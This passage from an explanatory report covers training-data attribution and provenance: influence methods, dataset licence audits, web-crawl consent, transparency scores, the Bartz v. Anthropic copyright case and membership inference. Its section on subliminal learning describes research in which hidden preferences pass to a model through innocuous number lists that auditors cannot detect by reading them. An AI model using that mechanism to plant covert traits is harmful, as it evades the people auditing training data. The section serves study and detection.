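BM25 found the right sentences for "himself" every time, presumably because the word is easy to search for. It scored low on facts partly because of the subtraction. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so after the subtraction BM25 is effectively searching for "France" alone. It did much better without the subtraction. An auditor tracing a real answer may have no incorrect version to subtract, and without one the influence scores were inadequate for "himself" and "anymore".

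The results for facts are hard to interpret. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by less than four points, so the researchers could use only 52 facts for one model and 261 for the other. For the Wikipedia model, 19 percent of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66 percent mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." K-FAC may have been wrong about these, or the model may have learned to guess "France" partly from seeing the word often.

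Sindlinger and colleagues used only small models and trained each one only once. The studies they cite of larger models had no better results for facts. Ruis and colleagues reported in 2025 that, for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Chang and colleagues found the same year that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact.

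Part of this failure may be fixable. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so that only their own documents could be the source. When each fact appeared in only one document, an attribution method called TRAK recovered about 90 percent of the right documents. With fifty documents per fact, it recovered less than 10 percent. Adding decoys phrased like the test question reduced recovery to almost zero. BM25, a keyword-search method, performed well throughout, helped by the distinctive invented names.

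They traced much of the problem to the loss. The gradient of the standard loss for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once a model has learned a fact, p is close to 1 for the token that states it. If p is 0.99, that token gets only 1 percent of its full weight, and the other tokens in the document outweigh it. Removing the factor and averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document raised recall of the correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

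They also ran a causal test of the new loss on an existing benchmark by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. The model's accuracy on the facts fell by 8 percent when they deleted the documents that standard TRAK ranked highest, and by 40 percent when they deleted those that the corrected version ranked highest.

Auditors may also want to trace a general behaviour, such as flattery, that no single output represents. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the output in the formula with a direction in the model's internal values that represents the behaviour. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on datasets in which half of the examples contained flaws such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Then they removed the examples their method scored highest and retrained the models. On all four datasets, this reduced their main model's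 malicious answers more than filtering by ordinary influence scores did. A simplified version of the method ran about 20 times faster and in many settings did about as well as ordinary influence scores.

### How far the methods agree

Different attribution methods often point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 training documents for each model. The methods come from four families, which score documents by gradients, by the model's internal values, by a separate model's measure of similar meaning, or by shared words.

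One test measured how often the scores from one method correctly predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods of the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65 percent only when one method used shared words and the other used similar meaning. The pattern was much the same for models of different makes and sizes.

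Two methods could agree and both be wrong. But Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. As with explanations of a loan refusal, the remedy is to commit to a method and its settings in advance.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a correct attribution may not help someone who reads the training documents. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated one of their experiments. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only properly formatted numbers and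 fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. For several animals, the student then named that animal more often than a control student trained on lists from a model that hadn't been given the instruction.

In a version of the experiment with politicians, a control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, while a student trained on number lists from a teacher that favored Trump mentioned him in about 78 percent. In the animal experiment, a simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's lists from control lists, with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

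Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the signal has no meaning a person could discover. An instruction to love owls slightly shifts the numbers a model produces, through accidental connections among its parameters. A student that starts with the same parameters has the same connections, so learning the shifted numbers also moves it towards owls. To test this, they added random noise to the parameters that teacher and student shared. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, whereas the noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaningful associations. Accidental connections would also explain why the effect usually requires a teacher and student derived from the same model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which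 traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the student's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, a widely used method that takes less computing power, trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect also depended on the text placed before the question. One student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in its training, and in 13 percent when they were missing. The untrained model's rate was 9 percent.

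Van der Weijden and colleagues also saw almost no effect in Ministral 8B, one of their three models. But a negative result in one set-up is little reassurance about another. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's student models, also based on Llama 3.1, named the target animal almost every time.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model writes its own answers, a biased judge model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge's hidden preference reached the student even though the student received no text from the judge. When the judge was built on a different model from the student, the experiment detected no transfer.

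Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on number lists like these and the model starts praising a politician. OLMoTrace would find no match for the praise in the lists. An influence function might rank the lists that caused the praise at the top, but an auditor who read them would see only numbers and might well dismiss the ranking as a mistake.

Searching for the signal with a model is more promising. Hadley and Gultepe gave the teacher its preference by adding a vector to its internal values, and found that the average gradient on the teacher's lists correlated with that vector. An auditor could compute this gradient before anyone trains on the data, but would need white-box access and some idea of which preference to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes other attempts to find the affected part of an otherwise harmless dataset.

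A provenance record would be simpler. If the company had logged which model wrote the lists and what instructions it was given, anyone could read "You love owls" in the log. If the teacher had instead acquired its preference in training, the log would identify the teacher but not the preference, so the auditor would have to test the teacher. In the reinforcement-learning case, the record would also have to cover the judge.

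### Answers that cite retrieved sources

Services such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for documents before answering and add them to the model's input. OLMoTrace searches for documents only after the model has finished, so they cannot affect the answer.

Suppose such a service gives an answer stating that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, with a citation to a museum's web page. Anyone can open the page and check for the date. If the service keeps a log of what it retrieved, an auditor can also confirm that the page was part of the model's input. Neither check shows that the model took the date from the page, since it might have learned the date in training. To find out, the auditor could change the date on the retrieved copy to 1964 and run the model again. If the answer is still 1962, the model didn't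 depend on the page for the date. The citation also doesn't show whether the page is right or whether the search missed pages that disagree.

When a citation covers a whole paragraph, the reader has to work out which statements it supports. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) proposes checking each claim separately. The system would split a sentence about a company's revenue and net income into two claims, search for evidence for each, and flag any that lack support. For figures, it also compares units and scale, so that a number in millions can't be matched to one in billions.

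In a trial, the system found support for 87.4 percent of 23,093 claims on financial questions and 69.6 percent of 3,082 claims on general questions checked against Wikipedia. The three researchers work for Domyn, a company that makes language models, and they used one of its models to judge whether the evidence supported each claim. They present the trial as a test of feasibility and did not compare the system with other methods or calibrate the model's judgments against those of human reviewers.

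The percentages need careful reading because the evidence behind them could be missing or wrong. The paper calls unsupported claims hallucinations (statements a model has made up), but on the Wikipedia questions, the top five sources the system retrieved often included none that supported the claim. Some of those claims may therefore be true, and "undecidable" would be a better label for them. In the financial trial, the evidence included the logs and outputs of the AI agents that had prepared the answer. If one agent misread a report, its output could count as support for the same mistake in the final advice.

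### When the training data is secret

Secrecy rules out most of these methods for an outsider:

| Method | What it requires | Can an outsider use it if the training data is secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word search, as in OLMoTrace | The full training text | No |
| Influence functions | The training examples, and the model or a close substitute | No |
| Searching data for subliminal traits | The data and a suitable model | No, although an outsider can test the finished model for the trait |
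| Checking citations | The answer and the cited sources | Yes, if the sources are accessible |

Secrecy about the model itself is easier to work around. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained substitute models on the same data as a target model, calculated attribution scores on the substitutes, and checked how well the scores predicted the target's behaviour when it was retrained on parts of the data. For GPT-2, a substitute of the same design and size had a rank correlation of 0.169, and one with a third fewer parameters had 0.165. Both figures are low, but the smaller substitute did almost as well as the larger one. For an image model, substitutes with a very different design did much worse. Training them to imitate the target's outputs helped little, so black-box access doesn't make up for not knowing the design.

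Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has the training data, because without it there are no examples to score. An outsider without the data can still test whether a particular text was in it, which matters in copyright lawsuits. They could also search a public copy of the web for the words of an answer. A match would show that the words were available to the developer, but not that the model had learned from them.

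A developer could run a tool like OLMoTrace on its secret training data and publish the results. Outsiders could examine any matching documents they were shown. But if the developer reported no match, outsiders would have to trust that the index covered all the training data.

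## An audit of the licences on public training datasets

Even when training data is public, the people who use it may not know where it came from or whether they have permission to use it. Researchers share datasets on hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where each dataset's page has a place for its licence, which states what the copyright owner lets others do with the work. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and legal experts, checked whether these entries were right. It traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections back to their creators and sources (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). These were fine-tuning datasets, which typically pair instructions with good answers. Developers use them to turn a model that predicts text into one that follows requests.

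### How the auditors traced a licence

For each dataset, the auditors gathered every licence mentioned on GitHub, on Hugging Face, in the research index Papers with Code or by the dataset's creators. They counted only licences that the creators had given to the data, which excluded licences for the accompanying code and Hugging Face labels added by someone else. If a dataset had several valid licences, they applied the strictest. They also went through about 500 papers to find the original sources of the text, because large collections often cite only the datasets they combine.

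The table compares their findings with the labels on Hugging Face. "Restricted" means that the licence allows only non-commercial or academic use.

| Auditors' finding | Datasets | Labelled commercial | Labelled restricted | No licence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 3 | 677 |
| Restricted | 432 | 122 | 93 | 217 |
| No licence found | 570 | 164 | 11 | 395 |

Hugging Face showed no licence for 69 percent of the datasets, and the shares on the other two sites were similar. The auditors reduced the share with no licence to 31 percent. Where Hugging Face did show a licence, its category differed from the one the auditors assigned in 300 of 569 cases. In 175 of those cases, the auditors had found no licence from the creators, so Hugging Face's label might be right, but they could not confirm it.

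The most serious errors are the 122 restricted datasets labelled for commercial use, because a company that relied on the labels would have broken the creators' stated terms. Mahari and colleagues report that the three sites were too permissive for 16 to 29 percent of datasets. Those figures also count restricted datasets for which a site showed no licence, which a cautious company would probably avoid. The errors often occurred because contributors mistook the licence on a repository's code for a licence on its data.

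Suppose a developer had trained a model on all 1,858 datasets and claimed that every creator allowed commercial use. The audit would support the claim for 856 datasets, contradict it for 432 and leave it undecided for 570, so the claim as a whole would fail.

Some of the 432 are open to dispute. About 12 percent of the licences in the audit were OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. The auditors counted these as a non-commercial licence, but the terms are a contract and may not bind someone who only downloads a dataset that an OpenAI customer made. Mahari and colleagues also argue that developers can often treat a dataset without a licence as open to commercial use, since its creators imposed no conditions. Relying on this seems risky, because US law gives creators copyright automatically, whether or not they publish a licence.

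### One web page followed into a model

An invented example shows how a licence gets lost. A gardener publishes a page about pruning pear trees with "CC BY-NC 4.0" in the footer. This Creative Commons licence lets anyone reuse the text for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. Five years later, the text is in the training data for a commercial model.

| Step | What a complete record holds | What went wrong |
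|---|---|---|
| Web page | Address, author, licence, the site's terms of service | Nothing yet |
| Crawl, 18 April 2019 | Crawler's name, date, hash of the copy, the site's instructions to crawlers on that day | The crawler obeyed the instructions but kept no copy of them |
| Filtered corpus | Hash of the crawled copy, version of the filter, hash of the result, licence carried over from the page | The filter deleted the footer as clutter, and the licence with it |
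| Instruction dataset | Hash of the filtered text, the model that wrote questions and answers from it, that model's terms, licence for the new text | The creators put their code under the permissive MIT licence, and a volunteer entered "MIT" for the data |
| Model | Version and hash of every dataset, the rule for choosing them, the licence relied on for each | The developer accepted all datasets with a commercial label, including this one |

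A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so an auditor can compare hashes to confirm that two copies are identical. If each record includes the hash of the file from the previous step, the auditor can follow the chain of records, called the data's lineage, from the model back to the gardener's page.

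The auditor can then apply the strictest terms found anywhere in the chain:

```
terms(item) = strictest of: its own licence, terms(each of its sources)

complete record:  strictest of (MIT, CC BY-NC)  = non-commercial
broken record:    strictest of (MIT, unknown)   = undecidable
```

The developer mistakenly read "MIT, unknown" as "MIT". The hashes would not have revealed the error, because the file without its footer has a valid hash. By the time someone finds the mistake, the developer may have to retrain the model to remove the page's influence. Mahari and colleagues mention a real case with a similar result. The makers of WizardCoder, a programming model, licensed it for commercial use although they had trained it on OpenAI output that came with restrictions.

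The rule fails when the licences in a chain conflict. Many licences have a share-alike clause, which requires anyone who adapts the data to release the result under the same licence. If two sources have different share-alike licences, there may be no single licence for the combined dataset that satisfies both.

### When websites change their minds

The crawler's instructions in the example come from robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may copy. The file has no legal force of its own, and website owners wrote their rules mainly for search engines. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative's next audit, covered about 14,000 websites used in three large training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It used the Internet Archive's old copies to track changes in each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016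 to April 2024.

In mid-2023, sites that completely blocked at least one of the AI-related crawlers in the study accounted for about 1 percent of the text in the three corpora. By April 2024 the share had risen to 5 to 7 percent, and among the largest sites it was 20 to 33 percent. Terms of service restricted crawling or AI use for roughly half of the text, although the estimate for RefinedWeb has a margin of error of 30 percentage points.

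C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, when most of the sites had no such rules, so these figures don't show how much text developers took against site owners' wishes. If the gardener blocked AI crawlers in 2023, a new crawl that obeyed the block would miss the page, but the 2019 copy would stay in C4. A consent record therefore needs a date, and the developer needs a policy on whether a later refusal applies to older copies.

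The record should also name the crawler. Owners of the largest sites behind C4 had blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 percent of those sites' text and Meta's from only 4.1 percent. Longpre and colleagues think owners often don't know every crawler they would have to list. About 4.5 percent of sites had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic says are not its own, without blocking its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. An auditor who read such a site's robots.txt file literally would conclude that Anthropic had permission, although the owner had evidently tried to refuse it.

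### Speech, video and the strictest source

A third audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), extended the work to 3,916 datasets, including 95 of speech and 104 of video. It compared each dataset's licence with the terms of its sources, which could be websites or language models that had generated some of the data.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
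|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content under a non-commercial dataset licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Share of content with a non-commercial restriction on a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Share of content where the dataset's licence does not reflect its sources' restrictions | 79% | 55% | 65% |

The restrictions on text often came from OpenAI and other companies whose terms forbid developing competing models. About 70 percent of the video and speech content came from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders to crawl it even if the uploader chose a permissive licence.

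The 99.8 percent figure is less alarming than it looks, because a dataset is counted if even one of its sources is restricted. If only 2 percent of all sources were restricted and each dataset drew on 200 sources at random, about 98 percent of datasets would include at least one restricted source, although nearly all of their text would be unrestricted. With source-level records, a developer could remove the restricted part and keep the rest. Many collections lack these records, so a cautious developer has to give up the whole collection.

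### Four formats for the record

Several groups have proposed standard formats for recording where data came from. The oldest of the four below is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, modelling it on the datasheets that come with electronic components.

| Format | What it holds | Who uses it | What gets checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers about why and how the creators made the dataset, what it contains, and its uses, distribution and upkeep | Mainly researchers who publish datasets | Whatever a reader or reviewer chooses to question |
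| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Standard fields for a dataset's source, its history and its permitted use | Businesses that buy or exchange data | Whatever the buyer chooses to check |
| Croissant | A machine-readable description of the files, their hashes, their structure and the licence | Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle | Software can check the format and the hashes |
| AI bill of materials (SPDX, CycloneDX) | A list of the models, datasets and software in a product, with versions, suppliers, hashes and licences | Software suppliers and security teams | Software can check the hashes and flag missing fields |

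Datasheets can hold the most context, such as how much the creators paid the people who labelled the data. But people have to read them one at a time, which is impractical for a model trained on hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues say developers were writing fewer datasheets and propose a "data provenance card" that software compiles from structured entries. When someone merges two datasets, the software can join their cards.

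American Express, IBM, Pfizer and Walmart were among the companies that worked on the Data & Trust Alliance standards, according to CDP Institute's *New Data Provenance Standards Launched*. In March 2025, the standards organisation OASIS Open (2025) announced a committee to develop them into formal technical standards, with Cisco, Intel and Microsoft among its sponsors.

None of the four formats requires an independent check of the entries. Automation can also spread errors. Hugging Face generates Croissant files from the information on a dataset's page, so if the page lists the licence as "MIT" by mistake, the Croissant file will too, and so will any bill of materials that relies on it. The Data Provenance Initiative found licence errors by having people read papers and repositories, and none of these formats replaces that work.

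### What developers disclose

The datasets in these audits are public, but outsiders who want to know about the data behind commercial models depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. It covers models such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

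On average, the companies earned 31 percent of the points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15 percent for describing its size, languages, subject areas and availability. Eight of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, earned no points for describing their data. The indicator on licensed data required only the five largest sources, but IBM was the only company to name its sources. The press has reported licensing deals by several of the others.

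The average score on all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Part of the fall reflects a harder test, since 55 indicators were new and others were stricter. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. The index credits disclosures without auditing the underlying data, so a company could in principle earn the point for licensed sources with an inaccurate list.

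Developers who release a model's weights don't usually disclose its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

Fully open models exist, but the transparency index leaves out non-profit and academic developers. One such model is OLMo, and OLMoTrace searches its public training data. Another is Apertus, for which a Swiss public consortium has released the weights, data and training code. The developers of Apertus also applied robots.txt opt-outs retroactively, removing a website's text from older crawls if the site had since opted out. An auditor could check whether they did this by comparing the published data with the opt-outs.

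Publishing a dataset doesn't mean that the data's owners agreed to its use. The Allen Institute built Dolma, one of the three corpora in the web-consent audit, for the first OLMo models. By April 2024, terms of service restricted crawling or AI use for about half of Dolma's text. Anyone can check this because the corpus is public, whereas a company that keeps its corpus secret avoids the same scrutiny.

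Some researchers avoid the problem by using only text that is in the public domain or has an open licence. The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, contains eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including old books, government documents and openly licensed code. Its creators trained models with 7 billion parameters on it and found that they performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. This result is encouraging because Mahari and colleagues cite earlier work in which excluding copyrighted or highly restricted text made models worse. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and nobody has shown that open text alone is enough to train a model close to today's best.

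Openly licensed corpora also depend on accurate licence labels, and an open licence can still impose conditions. Most licences in the first audit require users to credit the source, but a language model's answers seldom include that credit.

### Cost, secrecy and copyright

Keeping these records costs money. IBM, which earned every point for its training data in the transparency index, estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. The $4 million covers more than record-keeping. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* recommends starting with high-risk, high-value datasets, and adds that good records can save money by keeping a company from buying the same data twice.

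In *Establishing Data Provenance for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Werder, Ramesh and Zhang accept that provenance may raise costs in the short term, but expect it to build trust and expose errors. They cite a system for detecting hip fractures whose results depended partly on which scanner had produced an image and whether staff had marked it "urgent". A record of each image's origin would help an auditor test for this. The costs are easiest to justify if a company keeps records from the start, because reconstructing them later requires a manual search like the one the Data Provenance Initiative had to do.

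Companies may also regard their choice of data as a trade secret. A company could still show its records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, which is the outside-the-box access described earlier. Few seem willing to. At most two of the 13 companies in the index can have earned the point for giving a third party direct access to the data.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage disclosure, since a detailed list of sources could help someone sue. Confidential audits would not fully remove this fear, because a court might still order a company to hand over its records. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose its sources and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value clean data more than consumers do. Developers with more to lose in court are unlikely to disclose voluntarily, which is one argument for the disclosure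 laws the EU and California have adopted.

The most basic objection is that even a correct licence may not settle who owns the text. To make SQuAD, a dataset for testing reading comprehension, researchers took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid people to write more than 100,000 questions about them. The researchers could license the questions, but not the Wikipedia contributors' rights in the paragraphs. Similarly, even if the instruction dataset's creators had really granted an MIT licence, it would not cover the gardener's words.

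A developer may not always need a licence, because US law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use and EU law has an exception for data mining under certain conditions. Mahari and colleagues think fair use is less likely to cover datasets created specifically for training AI, because a developer who trains on them is using them for their original purpose. If so, licences matter more for the fine-tuning datasets in the first audit than for ordinary web pages.

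A provenance record contains facts needed to answer these legal questions, though those facts alone are not enough to settle them. For the pear-tree page, a complete record would show who wrote the text, what licence she chose, when the crawler copied it and whether she had refused permission by then. If the record listed only "MIT", the developer's lawyers would not know that her text was in the dataset.

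## Training-data records in a copyright lawsuit and under disclosure laws

In August 2024, the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in a federal court in California for copying their books without permission. Anthropic argued that the copying was fair use. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, came to depend largely on provenance, because the company held several copies of many books, obtained in different ways.

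### Where the books came from

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), using internal messages, testimony and experts' analysis of the files.

| Source | Date | Copies | How Anthropic got them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | January or February 2021 | 196,640 | A cofounder downloaded a collection he knew was pirated |
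| Library Genesis (LibGen) | June 2021 | At least 5 million | The same cofounder downloaded a pirate library |
| Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) | July 2022 | At least 2 million | The company downloaded a second pirate library |
| Print books | From 2024 | Millions | The company bought them, often used, and had them scanned |

Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Staff later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, for legal reasons. In February 2024 the company hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought print books in bulk, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

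All the files went into a central library that Anthropic planned to keep forever. Engineers picked subsets of it for "data mixes", the combinations of text they used to train particular models. The company kept books in the library even after deciding never to train on them.

The lawsuit concerned nine books by the three authors. Anthropic had bought and scanned all nine and had also downloaded pirated copies of six. The library held three pirated copies and at least one scan of Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*.

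### Why the judge separated bought copies from pirated ones

US judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use. Alsup applied them separately to the copies made for training, the scans of purchased books and the pirated copies in the library.

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use | For | Against |
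| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |

He found the training copies fair because the models used the books to learn to produce new text, and he compared this to a person reading widely and then writing. The authors did not claim that Claude had ever given users infringing copies of their books, and he wrote that the case would be different if it had.

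The scans were fair use for the narrower reason that each one replaced a print copy that Anthropic owned and was entitled to keep. The company destroyed each book after scanning it, so the number of copies did not grow, and it gave no scans to anyone outside the company.

Anthropic argued that the pirated copies had the same purpose as the training copies because it had downloaded them to train models. Alsup disagreed because the company had also kept pirated books that it never used for training or had finished using. He therefore treated building a permanent library as a separate use, one that other people would have to pay for. He quoted Anthropic's own lawyer against it: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose". Buying a copy later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

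Two files of *The Lost Night* could therefore contain the same words but have a different legal status because they came from different sources. The order sent the claims over the pirated copies to trial without finally holding Anthropic liable. Alsup had accepted the authors' version of the facts about those copies, as he had to at that stage.

Other judges have drawn the lines differently. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court judged Meta's downloading of books from pirate libraries by its eventual purpose, training. He ruled for Meta but suggested that authors with better evidence of harm to their market could win. Earlier in 2025, a Delaware judge had ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* that training a legal search tool was not transformative when the tool competed with the one it had learned from. Alsup distinguished that case because the tool did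 not write new text. The source of a copy decided what went to trial in *Bartz*, but it won't necessarily do so in every case.

### From seven million files to a list of works

The parties agreed to settle in August 2025, before the trial. Anthropic is paying $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The per-work amount is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750.

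Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers about 7 million files from LibGen and PiLiMi, and the lawyers first had to work out which books were in them, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*. They took ISBNs (the numbers that identify editions of books) from the text of the files, the pirate libraries' catalogues and copyright registrations. They looked up the publisher, title and author in commercial ISBN databases and matched each book to the US Copyright Office's records.

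A book qualified only if it passed three tests:

1. It had an ISBN or an Amazon identification number.
2. Its owner had registered the copyright within five years of publication.
3. The registration came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

About 3 million of the files were duplicates and 2.5 million were works in languages other than English, most of which had no US registration, according to The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live*. That left about 1.5 million works in English, and roughly a third of those passed all three tests. The list counts each copyright registration number once, so five files of the same novel count as one work.

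The settlement list records works that qualified for payment and omits many books that Anthropic downloaded. It also omits Books3. Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* was in the pirated part of the library only as a Books3 file, so that copy falls outside the settlement. Authors of unlisted works keep their right to sue.

The authors' lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, give one reason to think the list is nearly complete for the works it was meant to cover. In their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), they write that the price was fixed for up to 500,000 works, so Anthropic could have added some 17,000 more at no extra cost. Anthropic added none, although each addition would have protected it from another claim. This is fair evidence, but the company may not have thought the search worth the effort.

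The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By mid-April, rights holders had claimed 91.3 percent of the works, and owners of 1,802 works had validly opted out on time. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November and would cover about 70 percent of each award. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that authors and publishers have begun to receive these payments, at $2,203.56 per work. The rest is due after Anthropic's last payment into the fund, no later than September 2027.

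### An audit carried out by lawsuit

The authors did not know about LibGen and PiLiMi when they sued. Their lawyers say that Anthropic disclosed these sources only shortly before the main briefs were due, after "vigorously" resisting. During the case, Anthropic handed over more than 80,000 documents, the two sides litigated 17 disputes about evidence, and lawyers questioned witnesses in 20 depositions. The authors' lawyers had logged about 22,500 hours by December 2025, including work on the settlement.

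Few authors could pay for this. The law firms took the risk because copyright law sets a minimum award per work and the court let the authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her unregistered web page has neither advantage.

Even this inquiry left gaps in the public record. Anthropic had produced a spreadsheet showing what went into various data mixes, then took it back in April 2025, and the parties were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled. He held the missing information against Anthropic, which had the burden of proving fair use. A court can rule against a party that withholds a record, whereas an auditor would have had to report that the question was undecidable. Alsup found too little evidence to decide whether fair use covered copies made from the library for purposes other than training, and refused to rule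 in Anthropic's favour on them.

In the settlement, Anthropic states that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. According to the fair-use order, the company trained models on at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi. Both can be true if those models were never released commercially. Anthropic's statement does not mention Books3.

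This claim is close to auditable, because its scope is fairly clear and one counterexample would disprove it. But testing it would require the data mixes of each released model, which are not public. The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files once it has no other legal duty to keep them. Authors understandably asked for this, but afterwards nobody will be able to repeat the matching that produced the list of works.

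### Testing a model for a text

Without training-data records, an outsider can still use membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The usual test computes the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model assigns the words high probability. If the loss is below a threshold, the tester concludes that the model was trained on the text.

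To persuade a judge, the tester has to show that the method seldom accuses a developer falsely. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this is impossible for a commercial model and an ordinary text. They define the false-positive rate as follows:

```
false-positive rate = Pr[ T(f, x) falls in S ]

(f ranges over models trained on the same data without x)
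```

Here x is the disputed text, T is the test score and S is the range of scores that leads to an accusation. To measure the rate, an outsider would have to train the model many times without x and count how often T still falls in S. But outsiders don't have the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and each run would cost far too much.

Testers usually apply the test to other texts instead, which the model cannot have seen. This gives the false-positive rate for those texts, which can differ from the rate for the text in question. Suppose that half of all training runs without a certain novel would still give it a low loss, while every comparison novel always gets a high one. Testers would estimate a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for this novel is 50 percent.

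The choice of comparison texts causes further trouble:

- Articles published after the model's training data ends are certainly new to it, but they mention new events and people. The model may find them less predictable for that reason alone.
- Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike. But the developer may have collected that website a year earlier, in which case none of the disputed articles were in the data and the test has nothing to find.
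- An author's unpublished drafts are certainly not in the data, but the published version is more polished, and other people have quoted and discussed it.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last point with a hypothetical in which J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign the real book a higher probability than the Osborne version, because Wikipedia has pages about Harry Potter. The test would therefore indicate that the model was trained on the novels, even if the developer had carefully removed every line of them.

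Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests also often falsely flag texts that resemble a training example but were not in the data. They describe a scenario in which an auditor brings such a test to court and the developer discredits it by running it on these similar texts.

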